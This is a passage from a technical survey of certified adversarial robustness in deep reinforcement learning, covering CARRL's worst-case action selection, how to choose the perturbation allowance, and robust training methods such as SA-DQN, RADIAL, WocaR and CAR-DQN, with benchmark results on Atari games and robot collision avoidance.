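Caution reduces reward even if the agent computes every worst case exactly. A robot that gives a pedestrian more room takes a longer path and may run out of time. In one collision-avoidance run by Everett and colleagues, the observations were correct but the allowance was 2 metres. The robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

The best evidence for this cause comes from Pong. The agent used exact minima, so loose bounds cannot explain why its reward fell once the allowance exceeded the attack. Unfamiliar inputs probably explain little of the fall either, since moving the ball up a few pixels usually gives a picture that could occur in normal play.

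Still, aiming at the wrong height may not be the only reason too large an allowance lowers reward in Pong. Everett and colleagues expect a robust agent to hold its paddle in the middle of all possible ball positions. The attacker always moves the ball down by the full attack size, so this midpoint would match the true position when the allowance is twice the attack size. Yet reward peaked when the allowance was about equal to the attack size. Perhaps the agent hesitates when the possible positions lie both above and below its paddle, but we can't confirm this from the published scores.

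A researcher could measure how much caution alone lowers the reward by using a grid world small enough to solve exactly. The Q-values and bounds would then have no error, so any remaining fall in reward must come from the maximin rule.

### Looser bounds

CARRL's certified lower bounds become less accurate as the ball grows, because more ReLUs become undecided and the two lines that bound each one move farther apart. If a unit's input ranges from $-x$ to $x$, the lines are $x/2$ apart, so doubling the range doubles the possible error.

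Everett and colleagues show this for one observation in collision avoidance. They sampled observations throughout the ball and compared the lowest Q-value of the sharpest right turn with its certified bound. The two were close for a small ball, but for a large one the lowest sampled Q-value was 0.3 and the bound was 0.16. The difference of 0.14 is more than half the penalty for a collision, but it matters only if the bounds of other actions are less loose.

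The comparison with linear programming tests part of this explanation. At allowances below 0.1 metres, CARRL and the agent using linear programming chose the same action on over 99% of steps, so the looseness in the bounds that linear programming removes had almost no effect there. At larger allowances, their choices diverged and CARRL earned slightly less, so this looseness probably contributes to the fall in reward. But the reward curves stayed close, so most of the fall also occurred with the tighter bounds.

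Loose bounds could still be a major cause, because linear programming is also inexact. On the small image classifiers that Weng and colleagues tested, most of the looseness remained when they used it. If Q-networks behave similarly, most of the error affected both agents in the comparison.

A better test would replace CARRL's bounds with nearly exact minima and change nothing else. This is practical in collision avoidance because only two components are uncertain. At an allowance of 0.2 metres, a grid with points 1 centimetre apart has $41 \times 41 = 1{,}681$ positions, which a network with two layers of 64 units can evaluate in one batch. Any increase in reward over CARRL would show how much reward CARRL loses because its bounds are loose.

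### States the network never learned

A large ball can contain states unlike any in the training data, where the network's Q-values may be badly wrong. Lütjens and colleagues think this is probably why reward fell above an allowance of about 0.1 metres in their collision-avoidance test, since the robot explored only a small part of the state space during training. Everett and colleagues, who found the sharp fall above about 0.2 metres, describe a related problem in which cautious actions can take the robot itself into unfamiliar states, where the network's Q-values may be wrong even at the observation.

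Maximin is especially sensitive to these errors because it uses the lowest estimated value for each action. Suppose an action's true value is 0.8 throughout the ball, and the network's errors in separate regions are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate is about 0.72 on average among 10 regions and about 0.67 among 100. A larger ball contains more regions, so it makes the action look worse even though its true value has not changed.

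Some states in the ball are impossible, not just rare. In CartPole, with an allowance of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and an observed lean of 7 degrees, the ball includes leans of up to 12.7 degrees, but the episode ends once the lean exceeds 12 degrees. The DQN never had to choose an action in such a state, so training did not set its Q-values there. In collision avoidance, two agents that each have a radius of 0.5 metres collide when their centres are less than 1 metre apart. If the robot observes a distance of 1.1 metres between centres, an allowance of 0.2 metres adds positions in which the two already overlap.

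If an agent is still acting, the episode has not ended, so the agent could remove these states from the ball without weakening the guarantee. In CartPole, this only means trimming the box at the failure limits. The bounding method also works for the smaller box once the agent recentres the calculation on it.

To find out how much unfamiliar states matter, a researcher could train a second DQN from a much wider range of starting positions and run it with the same bounds and allowances. If unfamiliar states cause the fall, the fall should begin at a larger allowance for the second DQN. A more direct check would be to start episodes from states throughout the ball and compare the returns with the network's Q-values.

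### When every action has a bad worst case

In a crowded place, every available action may lead to a collision in at least one possible state. The worst-case values are then almost equal, so small differences determine which action the agent takes. Lütjens and colleagues note that the robot could stop or run away even with perfect Q-values. They compare this to the freezing-robot problem, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010 for navigation in dense crowds. The robot in the CARRL tests drives at a constant speed, so it can run away but cannot stop.

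In the extreme case, the ball covers every state. Each action's worst-case value is then its lowest Q-value over all states, which is the same for every observation, so the agent takes the same action at every step. In collision avoidance, it would change its heading by the same angle each time and drive in a circle or a straight line.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result for repeated attacks. If the attacker has enough freedom, the worst-case values of all states and actions fall to the same minimum, so the agent has nothing left to learn from. The paper illustrates excessive caution in a grid world with one rewarded goal and several cells that end the episode with a reward of −1. Here the attacker alters the agent's movements instead of its observations. An agent that planned for the worst case over a large set of such changes avoided the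 path to the goal.

The paper's remedy limits the attack separately in each state. The attacker must leave achievable at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap between the normal value and the worst-case value. As an approximation, the agent then prefers a safer action only if

$$\text{gain in worst-case value} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \text{loss in normal value}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent in the grid world reached the goal. In the two-action example, at an observation of −0.5 and an allowance of 0.9, switching to action 2 raises the worst-case value by 0.2 but lowers the value at the observation by 1, so under the same rule the agent would switch only if $\alpha$ were below 1/6. A rule of this kind limits how much value the agent loses for a small gain in safety, but it also gives up the highest guaranteed minimum.

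To test for this cause, a researcher can record the difference between the highest and lowest worst-case values at each step. If the robot stalls or runs away mainly when the difference is close to zero, the ranking no longer gives useful guidance. A second test is to replace maximin with minimax regret, because a state in which every action ends badly has little effect on regret. If the robot then starts moving towards its goal again, it probably had the freezing-robot problem.

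### Setting the allowance

Components that the agent knows exactly need no allowance. For a noisy sensor, twice the standard deviation on its data sheet is a reasonable start. Delays add to the allowance. If a pedestrian walks at 1.5 metres per second and the measured position is 0.1 seconds old, the pedestrian may have moved another 15 centimetres. The allowance can also differ between the two directions on the ground. One illustration by Everett and colleagues uses 0.1 and 0.2 metres.

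The limit on an attack depends on what the attacker can change without detection. For example, if a second sensor would reveal any position error above 0.3 metres, a hidden attack cannot be larger than that. Based on the tests, the best allowance seems to be close to the attack size. In the two-action example, it is 0.73 for an attack of 0.9.

For uniform noise, the best allowance in the tests was smaller than the largest error. The best allowance in the example is also smaller, at about 0.28 for noise of up to 0.9. In one of Lütjens and colleagues' collision-avoidance runs, noise of up to 0.4 metres made the plain DQN collide, but CARRL reached the goal with an allowance of only 0.1 metres.

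This conflicts with the rule of setting the allowance to two standard deviations of the noise. Uniform noise of up to 0.4 metres has a standard deviation of 0.23 metres, so the rule gives an allowance of 0.46 metres, which made the robot in these tests far too cautious. The larger allowance keeps the true state in the ball at every step, as the certificate requires, but the robot earns more reward with the smaller one. A designer has to decide whether the guarantee or the extra reward matters more.

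A designer who does not know whether an attack will occur can simulate the agent under several attack sizes and choose an allowance that performs close to the best at every size. In the example, the loss with an allowance of about 0.41 is less than 0.035 above the loss with the best allowance, both with correct observations and under an attack of 0.9.

*Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) criticises using one fixed limit for all states and components. A policy may be sensitive to an error in one component and barely affected by the same error in another, and a limit that suits one task may not suit another. The paper instead starts from an acceptable loss of return and derives separate limits from it. Its formula evaluates finished policies for tasks with continuous actions rather than choosing their actions. A CARRL designer could use such limits to identify which sensors most need improvement.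 They can't replace the allowance, because the certificate depends on how large an error can be, not on how much harm it would do.

### Adjusting the allowance during use

Everett and colleagues leave open the problem of adjusting the allowance during use without losing the guarantees. This is difficult because past observations can show that an allowance is too small but never that it is large enough. Suppose a pedestrian can walk at most 2 metres per second, and two position readings taken 0.1 seconds apart differ by 0.5 metres. The pedestrian can have moved at most 0.2 metres, so the errors in the two readings add up to at least 0.3 metres. At least one reading was therefore wrong by 0.15 metres or more, and the allowance must be at least that large.

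A long run of consistent readings gives no matching upper limit on the error, because an attacker can leave the observations alone for an hour and then falsify the next one. The agent can safely lower its allowance only if something else limits the error, such as a trustworthy accuracy estimate from the sensor. Otherwise it has to keep an allowance that covers the largest possible attack, or accept that the certificate may fail when an attack begins.

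### Choosing among several policies

An agent can learn from its rewards which level of caution works, instead of estimating the attack size. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, argue that policies trained for the strongest attack perform poorly under weak attacks or none. Their method, PROTECTED, trains several policies and chooses among them during use.

The goal is low regret over many episodes, meaning the agent should collect almost as much reward as the best single policy would have against the same attacks. If the comparison includes every possible policy, no efficient method can always achieve this, even if the attacker has only one false observation available in each state. The proof uses pairs of states that behave very differently but that the attacker can disguise as each other, so it may not apply to tasks where small errors have small effects.

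PROTECTED therefore compares the agent only with a small set of trained policies. At the start of each episode, it draws one policy at random according to a set of weights. At the end, it divides the total reward by the probability of having drawn that policy and adds the result to the policy's record. Policies with better records receive larger weights. With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes and $H$ steps per episode, each worth at most 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

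$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}} + \text{gap},$$

where the gap is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, under any attack. For five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about 20% of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 1% would take about 322,000 episodes.

The training algorithm tries to keep both $K$ and the gap small by looking for new policies that each beat every random mixture of the existing ones by as much as possible under some attack. Some tasks still require a very large set. Liu and colleagues construct one with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4.

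In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, a few policies were enough. The table compares five policies with WocaR-PPO, which trains a single policy for the worst case. Each cell gives the mean score without an attack, then under PA-AD, the strongest attack tested.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3616 / 2579 | 3652 / 2896 |
| Walker2d | 4156 / 2722 | 6319 / 5803 |
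| HalfCheetah | 6032 / 4269 | 7095 / 4411 |
| Ant | 5596 / 3164 | 5769 / 4312 |

The improvement in Walker2d is large in both conditions. In HalfCheetah under attack, PROTECTED leads by only 142 points, and its scores have a standard deviation of 718. The scores are averages over 50 episodes, but the agent needed up to 800 to identify its best policy, so the scores probably come from agents that had already adapted. When the attack on Ant switched on and off, PROTECTED also earned more on average than the fixed policies. Training took about twice as long as for earlier methods.

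*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) applies a similar idea to drones that must keep clear of other aircraft. Its system switches during use between policies prepared for several attack strengths, without retraining. The paper calls the system "antifragile" because its expected reward rises over time under an unfamiliar attack. The reward rises only because the system gets better at picking from its existing policies. The term doesn't mean that the system does better with an attack than without one. The proof assumes that the attack strength changes slowly or stays constant for long periods.

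A CARRL agent could use the same approach with a single DQN by treating allowances such as 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 metres as four policies. This would need no extra training, and the regret bound would be relative to the best of the four fixed allowances. But a robot would learn that an allowance is too small partly by colliding, and hundreds of trial episodes are acceptable only in simulation or where mistakes do little harm. The certificate could also fail during any episode in which the agent tried an allowance below the attack size.

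## Training Q-networks whose worst-case values are usable

CARRL works on a DQN already trained with correct observations and greedy actions. This avoids further training but creates two problems.

The first problem is that the agent is trained under different assumptions from those it acts on. A DQN's training target uses the value of the best action in the next state, so its Q-values describe an agent that observes the state correctly and acts greedily from then on. A CARRL agent allows for false observations and often chooses an action other than the greedy one. Training the agent with the same action-selection rule it will later use can remove this mismatch.

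The second is loose bounds. How loose a bound is depends on the network's weights as well as on the function they compute. The function $1 + \text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s+0.5)$ has a minimum of 0.5 on the ball from −1.5 to 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0. A network with one unit in each of two layers can compute exactly the same function:

$$Q(s) = 0.5 + \text{ReLU}\big(0.5 - \text{ReLU}(s+0.5)\big).$$

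Here the inner unit outputs between 0 and 1, the outer unit outputs between 0 and 0.5, and interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of 0.5. Ordinary training does not favor the second set of weights over the first. If the training loss includes the bounds, gradient descent can find weights that make them tight.

### Pessimistic Q-learning

Sun and Zheng address the mismatch by using maximin during training as well as afterwards. Their basic algorithm keeps a table of Q-values for true states, which the agent can see in training but not in use. At each step:

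1. For every possible observation, the agent's policy $\pi$ selects the action with the highest worst-case value in the ball around it.
2. The attacker looks up the true state $s$ and picks the observation $\omega(s)$ that makes $\pi$ choose the action with the lowest Q-value in $s$.
3. The agent receives this false observation and takes the action $\pi$ selects, or occasionally a random one to explore.
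4. The environment returns a reward $r$ and the next true state $s'$, and the algorithm updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(\omega(s'))) - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Ordinary Q-learning would use the best action in $s'$. This update uses the action that the cautious agent would take there under attack.

The change corrects the earlier mistake at the fork, where one road gives a reward of 6 and the other leads to a junction with two states that the attacker can disguise as each other. The cautious agent always turns left at the junction and gets a reward of 10 half the time. The update therefore gives the second road a value of 5 instead of 10, and the agent takes the first road.

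The Q-values may never converge, because they depend on the policy, which is itself computed from them. Suppose an attacker can make states X and Y look alike, so that the agent takes the same action in both, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In Y, action 1 earns 5 and action 2 earns 10, and either one ends the episode. In X, action 2 earns 4.8 and ends the episode, while action 1 earns nothing and leads to Y. If the agent plans to take action 2, then action 1 is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ in X and 5 in Y. Its worst-case value of 5 is higher than action 2's 4.8, so the agent switches to action 1. Action 1 is then worth only $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ in X, which is less than 4.8, so the agent switches back. If the algorithm recomputes all values at once, it repeats this cycle forever.

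Sun and Zheng still bound the loss for a version that updates all states together. They assume a finite number of states $|S|$, rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, and rewards and transition probabilities that change by at most $l_r$ and $l_p$ per unit of distance between states. In the long run, the attacked agent's Q-values fall short of the optimal values without attack by at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = 2\epsilon\gamma\left(l_r + l_p\,|S|\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

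The bound shrinks to zero as the attack size does, but it is rarely informative. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor before $\Delta$ is 19,900. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total value is at most 100, so even with $l_p = 0$ the bound is informative only when $\epsilon\, l_r$ is below about 0.0025.

For larger tasks, Sun and Zheng train a DQN with the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a} \min_{m \in M} Q(m, a),$$

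where $M$ is a set of possible next states. This is more pessimistic than the table's update, because it passes back the worst-case value itself instead of the chosen action's value in the true state. At the junction that worst-case value is 0, so the second road would be worth 0 instead of 5. The agent would then prefer a first road that paid only 3, although the second road would earn it 5 on average. The better $M$ narrows down the true state, the smaller this error becomes.

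### Narrowing the set of possible states

The agent's running set of possible true states, or belief set, starts as the ball around the first observation. After taking action $a_t$ and receiving the next observation, the agent computes

$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : P(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\} \cap \mathcal{B}(s_{\text{adv},t+1}, \epsilon_{\text{rob}}).$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The update does not require a model of the attacker.

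Computing these intersections exactly is impractical with many continuous components, so Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network to track several guesses about the true state at once. The network learns from episodes in which both the agent and the attacker act at random. The DQN then takes its minimum over the guesses. A skilled attacker might steer the guesses away from the true state, and Sun and Zheng leave the design of such an attack open.

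When observations are images, small independent changes to every pixel almost always produce a picture that the game could never display. Sun and Zheng therefore clean each image with a diffusion model trained on screens from unattacked games. The agent adds a little more noise to its observation, runs several denoising steps, and repeats this to get a small set of plausible screens. It then applies maximin to that set. The clean-up doesn't require knowing the attack size. An agent trained against changes of 1/255 per pixel still scored 19.3 or more in Pong against three attacks of 15/255.

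The method depends on the attack producing images that the environment could not produce. In the Pong test by Everett and colleagues, the attacker moved the ball a few pixels, which gives an ordinary screen, so nothing in the image would lead a denoiser to move the ball back. Sun and Zheng suggest combining denoising with the history-based belief to counter an attacker who changes both the pixels and the meaning of the image.

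In tests with parts of the method removed, pessimistic training and maximin made a large difference in the grid world. The belief network with an ordinary DQN scored 45.7 under attack, compared with 176 for the full method. In Pong, the denoiser with an ordinary DQN scored 18.8 and the full method scored 19.3. With 10 episodes each and standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.8, that difference could easily be chance.

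### Training the greedy action to stay the same

Other methods keep the greedy rule and train the network so that small perturbations rarely change the action it chooses. Simply attacking the agent during training does not achieve this. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of a DQN's training frames, the agent scored 10.1 in Pong without attack and −21 under attack.

Their own method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. Let $a_g$ be the greedy action in the true state $s$. For each sampled state, the penalty is

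$$\max\Big\{ \max_{\hat s \in \mathcal{B}(s)} \max_{a \ne a_g} \big[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a_g)\big],\; -c \Big\}.$$

The inner part finds the point in the ball where another action's Q-value minus that of $a_g$ is largest. Training lowers this difference until $a_g$ leads by at least a small margin $c$ throughout the ball.

The search over the ball can use PGD, which may miss the worst state, or certified bounds, which may overestimate how bad that state is. Only training with the bounds encourages tight certificates. In a later comparison on Bank Heist, SA-DQN trained with PGD scored 966 under attack and had no certified actions. Trained with bounds, it scored 1,232, and 99% of its actions were certified not to change under attack. Training with bounds is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants useful lower bounds for CARRL.

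Near a boundary between two actions, the penalty pushes the network toward contradictory preferences. In the two-action example, action 1 has the higher value at $s = 0.2$ (1.4 to 1.2), and action 2 has the higher value at $s = 0.5$ (1.5 to 0.5). With a ball of radius 0.3, the network cannot satisfy the penalty for both samples, because the sample at 0.2 pushes it to prefer action 1 at 0.5, and the sample at 0.5 pushes it to prefer action 2 at 0.2.

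Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, reduce this conflict by weighting it. Their method, RADIAL, uses interval arithmetic to bound every action's Q-value over the ball. For each alternative $y$ to the action taken, $a$, it computes

$$\text{Overlap}(y) = \max\big(0,\; Q_u(s,y) - Q_l(s,a) + \tfrac12 D(y)\big), \qquad D(y) = \max\big(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big),$$

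and adds up $D(y) \times \text{Overlap}(y)$. If the two ranges of values do not overlap, no allowed perturbation can make $y$ overtake $a$. If they do overlap but the actions are almost equally good in the true state, $D(y)$ is small and so is the penalty.

At $s = 0.2$ with a radius of 0.3, the overlap is $1.5 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1$ and the penalty is 0.22, because action 1 leads by only 0.2. At $s = -0.5$ with a radius of 0.9, the overlap is also 1.1, but action 1 leads by 1, so the penalty is 1.1. RADIAL penalizes the second case more heavily because changing the action there loses more value in the true state.

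Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents for perturbations of 1/255 and then tested them against larger ones. In Pong at 5/255, RADIAL still scored 21 while SA-DQN's score fell to −19.75, even though SA-DQN had more certified actions at 1/255. RADIAL took 17 hours to train and SA-DQN took 35 on the same hardware, including the initial standard training.

### The value of a policy under continuing attack

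SA-DQN and RADIAL consider one state at a time, so neither can learn that a road is risky because of what an attacker can do at its end. WocaR, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns this with a second network. As Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe it, the second network estimates the value $\underline{Q}$ of the current policy $\pi$ under continuing attack. Its training target is

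$$r + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in A_{\text{adv}}(s', \pi)} \underline{Q}(s', \hat a),$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s', \pi)$ contains every action that some allowed false observation could make the agent take in $s'$. Certified bounds identify these actions: if an action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, no perturbation can make it greedy. WocaR can therefore learn from ordinary experience without running an attacker.

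Training favours actions with high values under attack. It also penalises unstable choices, most heavily in states where a wrong action would do the most damage.

CARRL's worst-case value, $Q_L(s_{\text{adv}}, a)$, is the lowest ordinary Q-value over the states that could have produced the present observation, with later observations assumed correct. $\underline{Q}(s, a)$ is instead computed for a known present state, with false observations assumed at every later step. The table shows the results at the fork, where the present observation is certain.

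| Value at the fork | First road | Second road |
|---|---|---|
| CARRL's worst-case value, from ordinary Q-values | 6 | 10 |
| Value under continuing attack, greedy policy | 6 | 0 |
| Value under continuing attack, always turning left | 6 | 5 |

An agent that faces false observations both now and later needs both ideas, and could combine them by computing certified lower bounds on $\underline{Q}$ over the ball around its observation. But $\underline{Q}$ is defined for one particular policy, so switching to a new action-selection rule would make it out of date. The same circularity can keep pessimistic Q-learning from converging.

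### Does robustness have to cost reward?

Zhang and colleagues proved that under attack there may be no single policy that is best in every state, which suggests that robustness conflicts with ordinary reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that this conflict almost disappears in practice. They assume that all states within the attacker's reach of any state $s$ have the same optimal action as $s$, which they call the consistency assumption of policy. If this holds, an agent with the true optimal Q-values takes the right action whatever false observation it receives, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack.

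Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of trained DQNs to ordinary training, which reduces the average Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the training equation. A small average can hide large errors in narrow places. Suppose states run from 0 to 1, and the network prefers the wrong action only in ten evenly spaced strips, each 0.001 wide. It is wrong in 1% of states and would do well in ordinary play. But every state lies within about 0.05 of a strip, so an attacker who can shift the network's input that far can always cause a mistake. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every average-type error measure, and that making the largest error small prevents them. Limiting the largest error would also help CARRL, whose certificate needs such a limit to account for errors in the Q-values.

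No algorithm can compute the largest error over all states, so CAR-DQN approximates it. For each stored transition, it searches the ball around the true state for the point where the Q-value differs most from the training target. It then gives more weight to the transitions with the largest differences. The table shows the CAR-DQN paper's results on Bank Heist for perturbations of 1/255, where every robust method used certified bounds.

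| Method | Score without attack | Score under PGD | Certified actions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0% | not given |
| SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 99.1% | 27 hours |
| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 98.2% | 12 hours |
| WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 98.7% | 20 hours |
| CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 97.4% | 14 hours |

Without an attack, three of the four robust agents scored about as well as the plain DQN or slightly better. In Road Runner, a DQN trained on the average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under PGD, while CAR-DQN scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 under PGD. A version that searched the ball but weighted all moves equally scored 36,760 under PGD, so most of the gain came from searching the ball and a smaller part from emphasising the worst moves.

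The consistency assumption fails at any state from which the attacker can reach a tie between the best actions, or a jump in the Q-values that changes the best action. Li and colleagues argue that such states are very rare in complex tasks, with a volume of about $\epsilon^d$ for states with $d$ components. That estimate fits isolated ties, but when the Q-values are continuous, actions tie along the whole boundary between neighbouring regions with different best actions. In a unit square with a straight boundary across the middle, an attack size of 0.05 affects 10% of the states, while a single tie point would affect 1%. In the two-action example, an attack size of 0.9 affects all states from −0.65 to 1.15, or 30% of the range from −3 to 3.

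If every state in a connected region shared its best action with its neighbours, as the assumption requires, one action would be best everywhere in the region. The assumption therefore fails in CartPole, where the agent must sometimes push left and sometimes right. Atari screens come much closer to satisfying it, because a change of 1/255 is a single shade of grey, and two real screens that call for different actions usually differ by far more than that in at least one pixel.

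*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, the 2025 follow-up, replaces the assumption with a new decision process in which the attacker may show only states with the same optimal action as the true state. The optimal policy is then robust by construction, but the result does not cover an attacker who can show states with a different optimal action. The paper also shows that, in smooth environments, repeated updates with its robust training rule end up within $2\gamma\epsilon L/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal Q-values, where $L$ depends on how quickly rewards and transitions change. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $198\,\epsilon L$.

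The assumption is much less plausible in the continuous grid world that Sun and Zheng test, where most false observations are valid positions that may require a different action. They use DP-DQN, their denoising agent, for the Atari games and BP-DQN, which uses the belief network, for the grid world.

| Task and attack | DQN | SA-DQN | WocaR | BP-DQN or DP-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, no attack | 156.5 | 20.8 | −63 | 163 |
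| Grid world, PGD of 0.5 | −53 | −100 | −63.2 | 176 |
| Pong, no attack | 21 | 21 | 21 | 19.9 |
| Pong, learned attack of 15/255 | −21 | −20 | −21 | 19.3 |
| Freeway, no attack | 34 | 30 | 31.2 | 28.8 |
| Freeway, learned attack of 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 21.6 | 28.8 |

SA-DQN and WocaR lost most of their reward in the grid world, even without an attack, because they were trained for stable actions. Sun and Zheng suspect that loose interval bounds and the mismatch between training and use also contributed. WocaR's score of 21.6 in Freeway is less impressive than it looks, because the agent moved forward whatever it saw. Training for robustness therefore seems to reduce reward substantially only when a perturbation hides something the agent needs to know. In this respect, a robot moving among pedestrians is closer to the grid world than to Atari, because perturbing its sensors can hide information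 it needs.

### Misjudged alternatives

A greedy agent only needs the best action to rank first. CARRL may take the second- or third-ranked action when the greedy one has a bad worst case, so it needs reasonable Q-values for all actions. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz reports that networks trained to resist attacks give inaccurate values for actions other than the best one.

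The training losses suggest how this could happen. SA-DQN's penalty falls as the greedy action's lead grows, whether or not the true difference in reward is that large. RADIAL lowers the upper bounds of the alternatives until its margin is met. Ordinary training could correct the resulting values, but only for actions the agent takes, and late in training the agent rarely takes the alternatives. Suppose three actions are truly worth 5, 4.8 and 1, and the network estimates their values as 5, 2 and 2.5. A greedy agent takes the first action and loses nothing. If CARRL rejects the first action, it may choose the third, which is worth 3.8 less than the second.

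The Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a test that Oikarinen and colleagues propose for robust agents, also depends on the network ranking actions correctly. At each step, it finds the actions an attacker might cause and follows the one with the lowest Q-value. If the ranking is wrong, the test follows the wrong action and can overstate the agent's robustness. A designer can check the ranking by making the agent take its second-ranked action once, letting it play on normally, and comparing the return with that action's Q-value.

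According to Li and colleagues, Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that leading robust agents are still sensitive to some image changes that an attacker can find without using the agent's policy. Her *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence that certified adversarial training limits how well agents generalise.

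Oikarinen and colleagues report results that partly conflict with this. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of three games and tested them on the full range of levels. In Fruitbot, the RADIAL agent scored 28.0 on the training levels, below the ordinary agent's 30.2, but both scored 26.1 on the full range. Results in Coinrun were similar, and in Jumper the RADIAL agent scored slightly lower, at 3.9 against 4.2. These agents used PPO, which learns action probabilities instead of Q-values, so the test doesn't show how accurate a DQN's Q-values are for lower-ranked actions.

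### Newer training methods

Recent work mostly tries to account for long-term damage more efficiently. In alternating training, an older approach, the agent and a learned attacker take turns improving, which roughly doubles the experience needed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) avoids this by using one network for both. This is possible because the attacker gains exactly what the agent loses, so its value function is the agent's with the sign reversed. The method also replaces the hard limit on the attacker's choice with a penalty, which lets the algorithm work out a strong attack from the agent's own values. Like a DQN, the agent learns from stored experience, but it is designed for continuous actions such as motor forces.

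Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, uses episodes the agent played without an attack to estimate its return under one. Certified bounds give the factor by which a perturbation could lower the probability of each good action or raise that of each bad one. Advis multiplies these factors along the episode and weights the return by the product. The weights become unreliable over long episodes. If every action becomes 10% less likely, for example, the weight after 50 steps is about 0.005. Advis therefore uses short stretches of play and raises the attack size gradually during training.

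Andam and colleagues' tests also show that an evaluation can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. The settings that produced the strongest learned attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 typically used in earlier work. On simulated robots, Advis had the best worst-case performance of the methods they compared.

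*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits the attack separately in each state. To do this in large tasks, it trains a separate network to predict the return the agent could still achieve at each attack strength. On a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross, the attack weakens so that the agent can still learn to cross. The paper reports better robustness across a range of attack sizes than training with one fixed size or random sizes.

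None of these methods combines robust training with certified action selection. They use bounds or attacks to train the network, but the trained agent acts on the observation as received. Pessimistic Q-learning uses maximin in both training and play, but it takes the minimum over sampled states and doesn't certify it. No one appears to have published a test of CARRL on a network trained with RADIAL, WocaR or CAR-DQN, although such a test would need no new algorithm.

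Such a test should use allowances larger than the perturbations in training, because the greedy and robust-optimal actions are the same whenever the greedy action stays best throughout the ball. On Bank Heist at 1/255, this holds for at least 97% of the robust agents' decisions. The two rules would differ mainly under stronger attacks, where the certificates from training no longer hold and the values of the lower-ranked actions matter.
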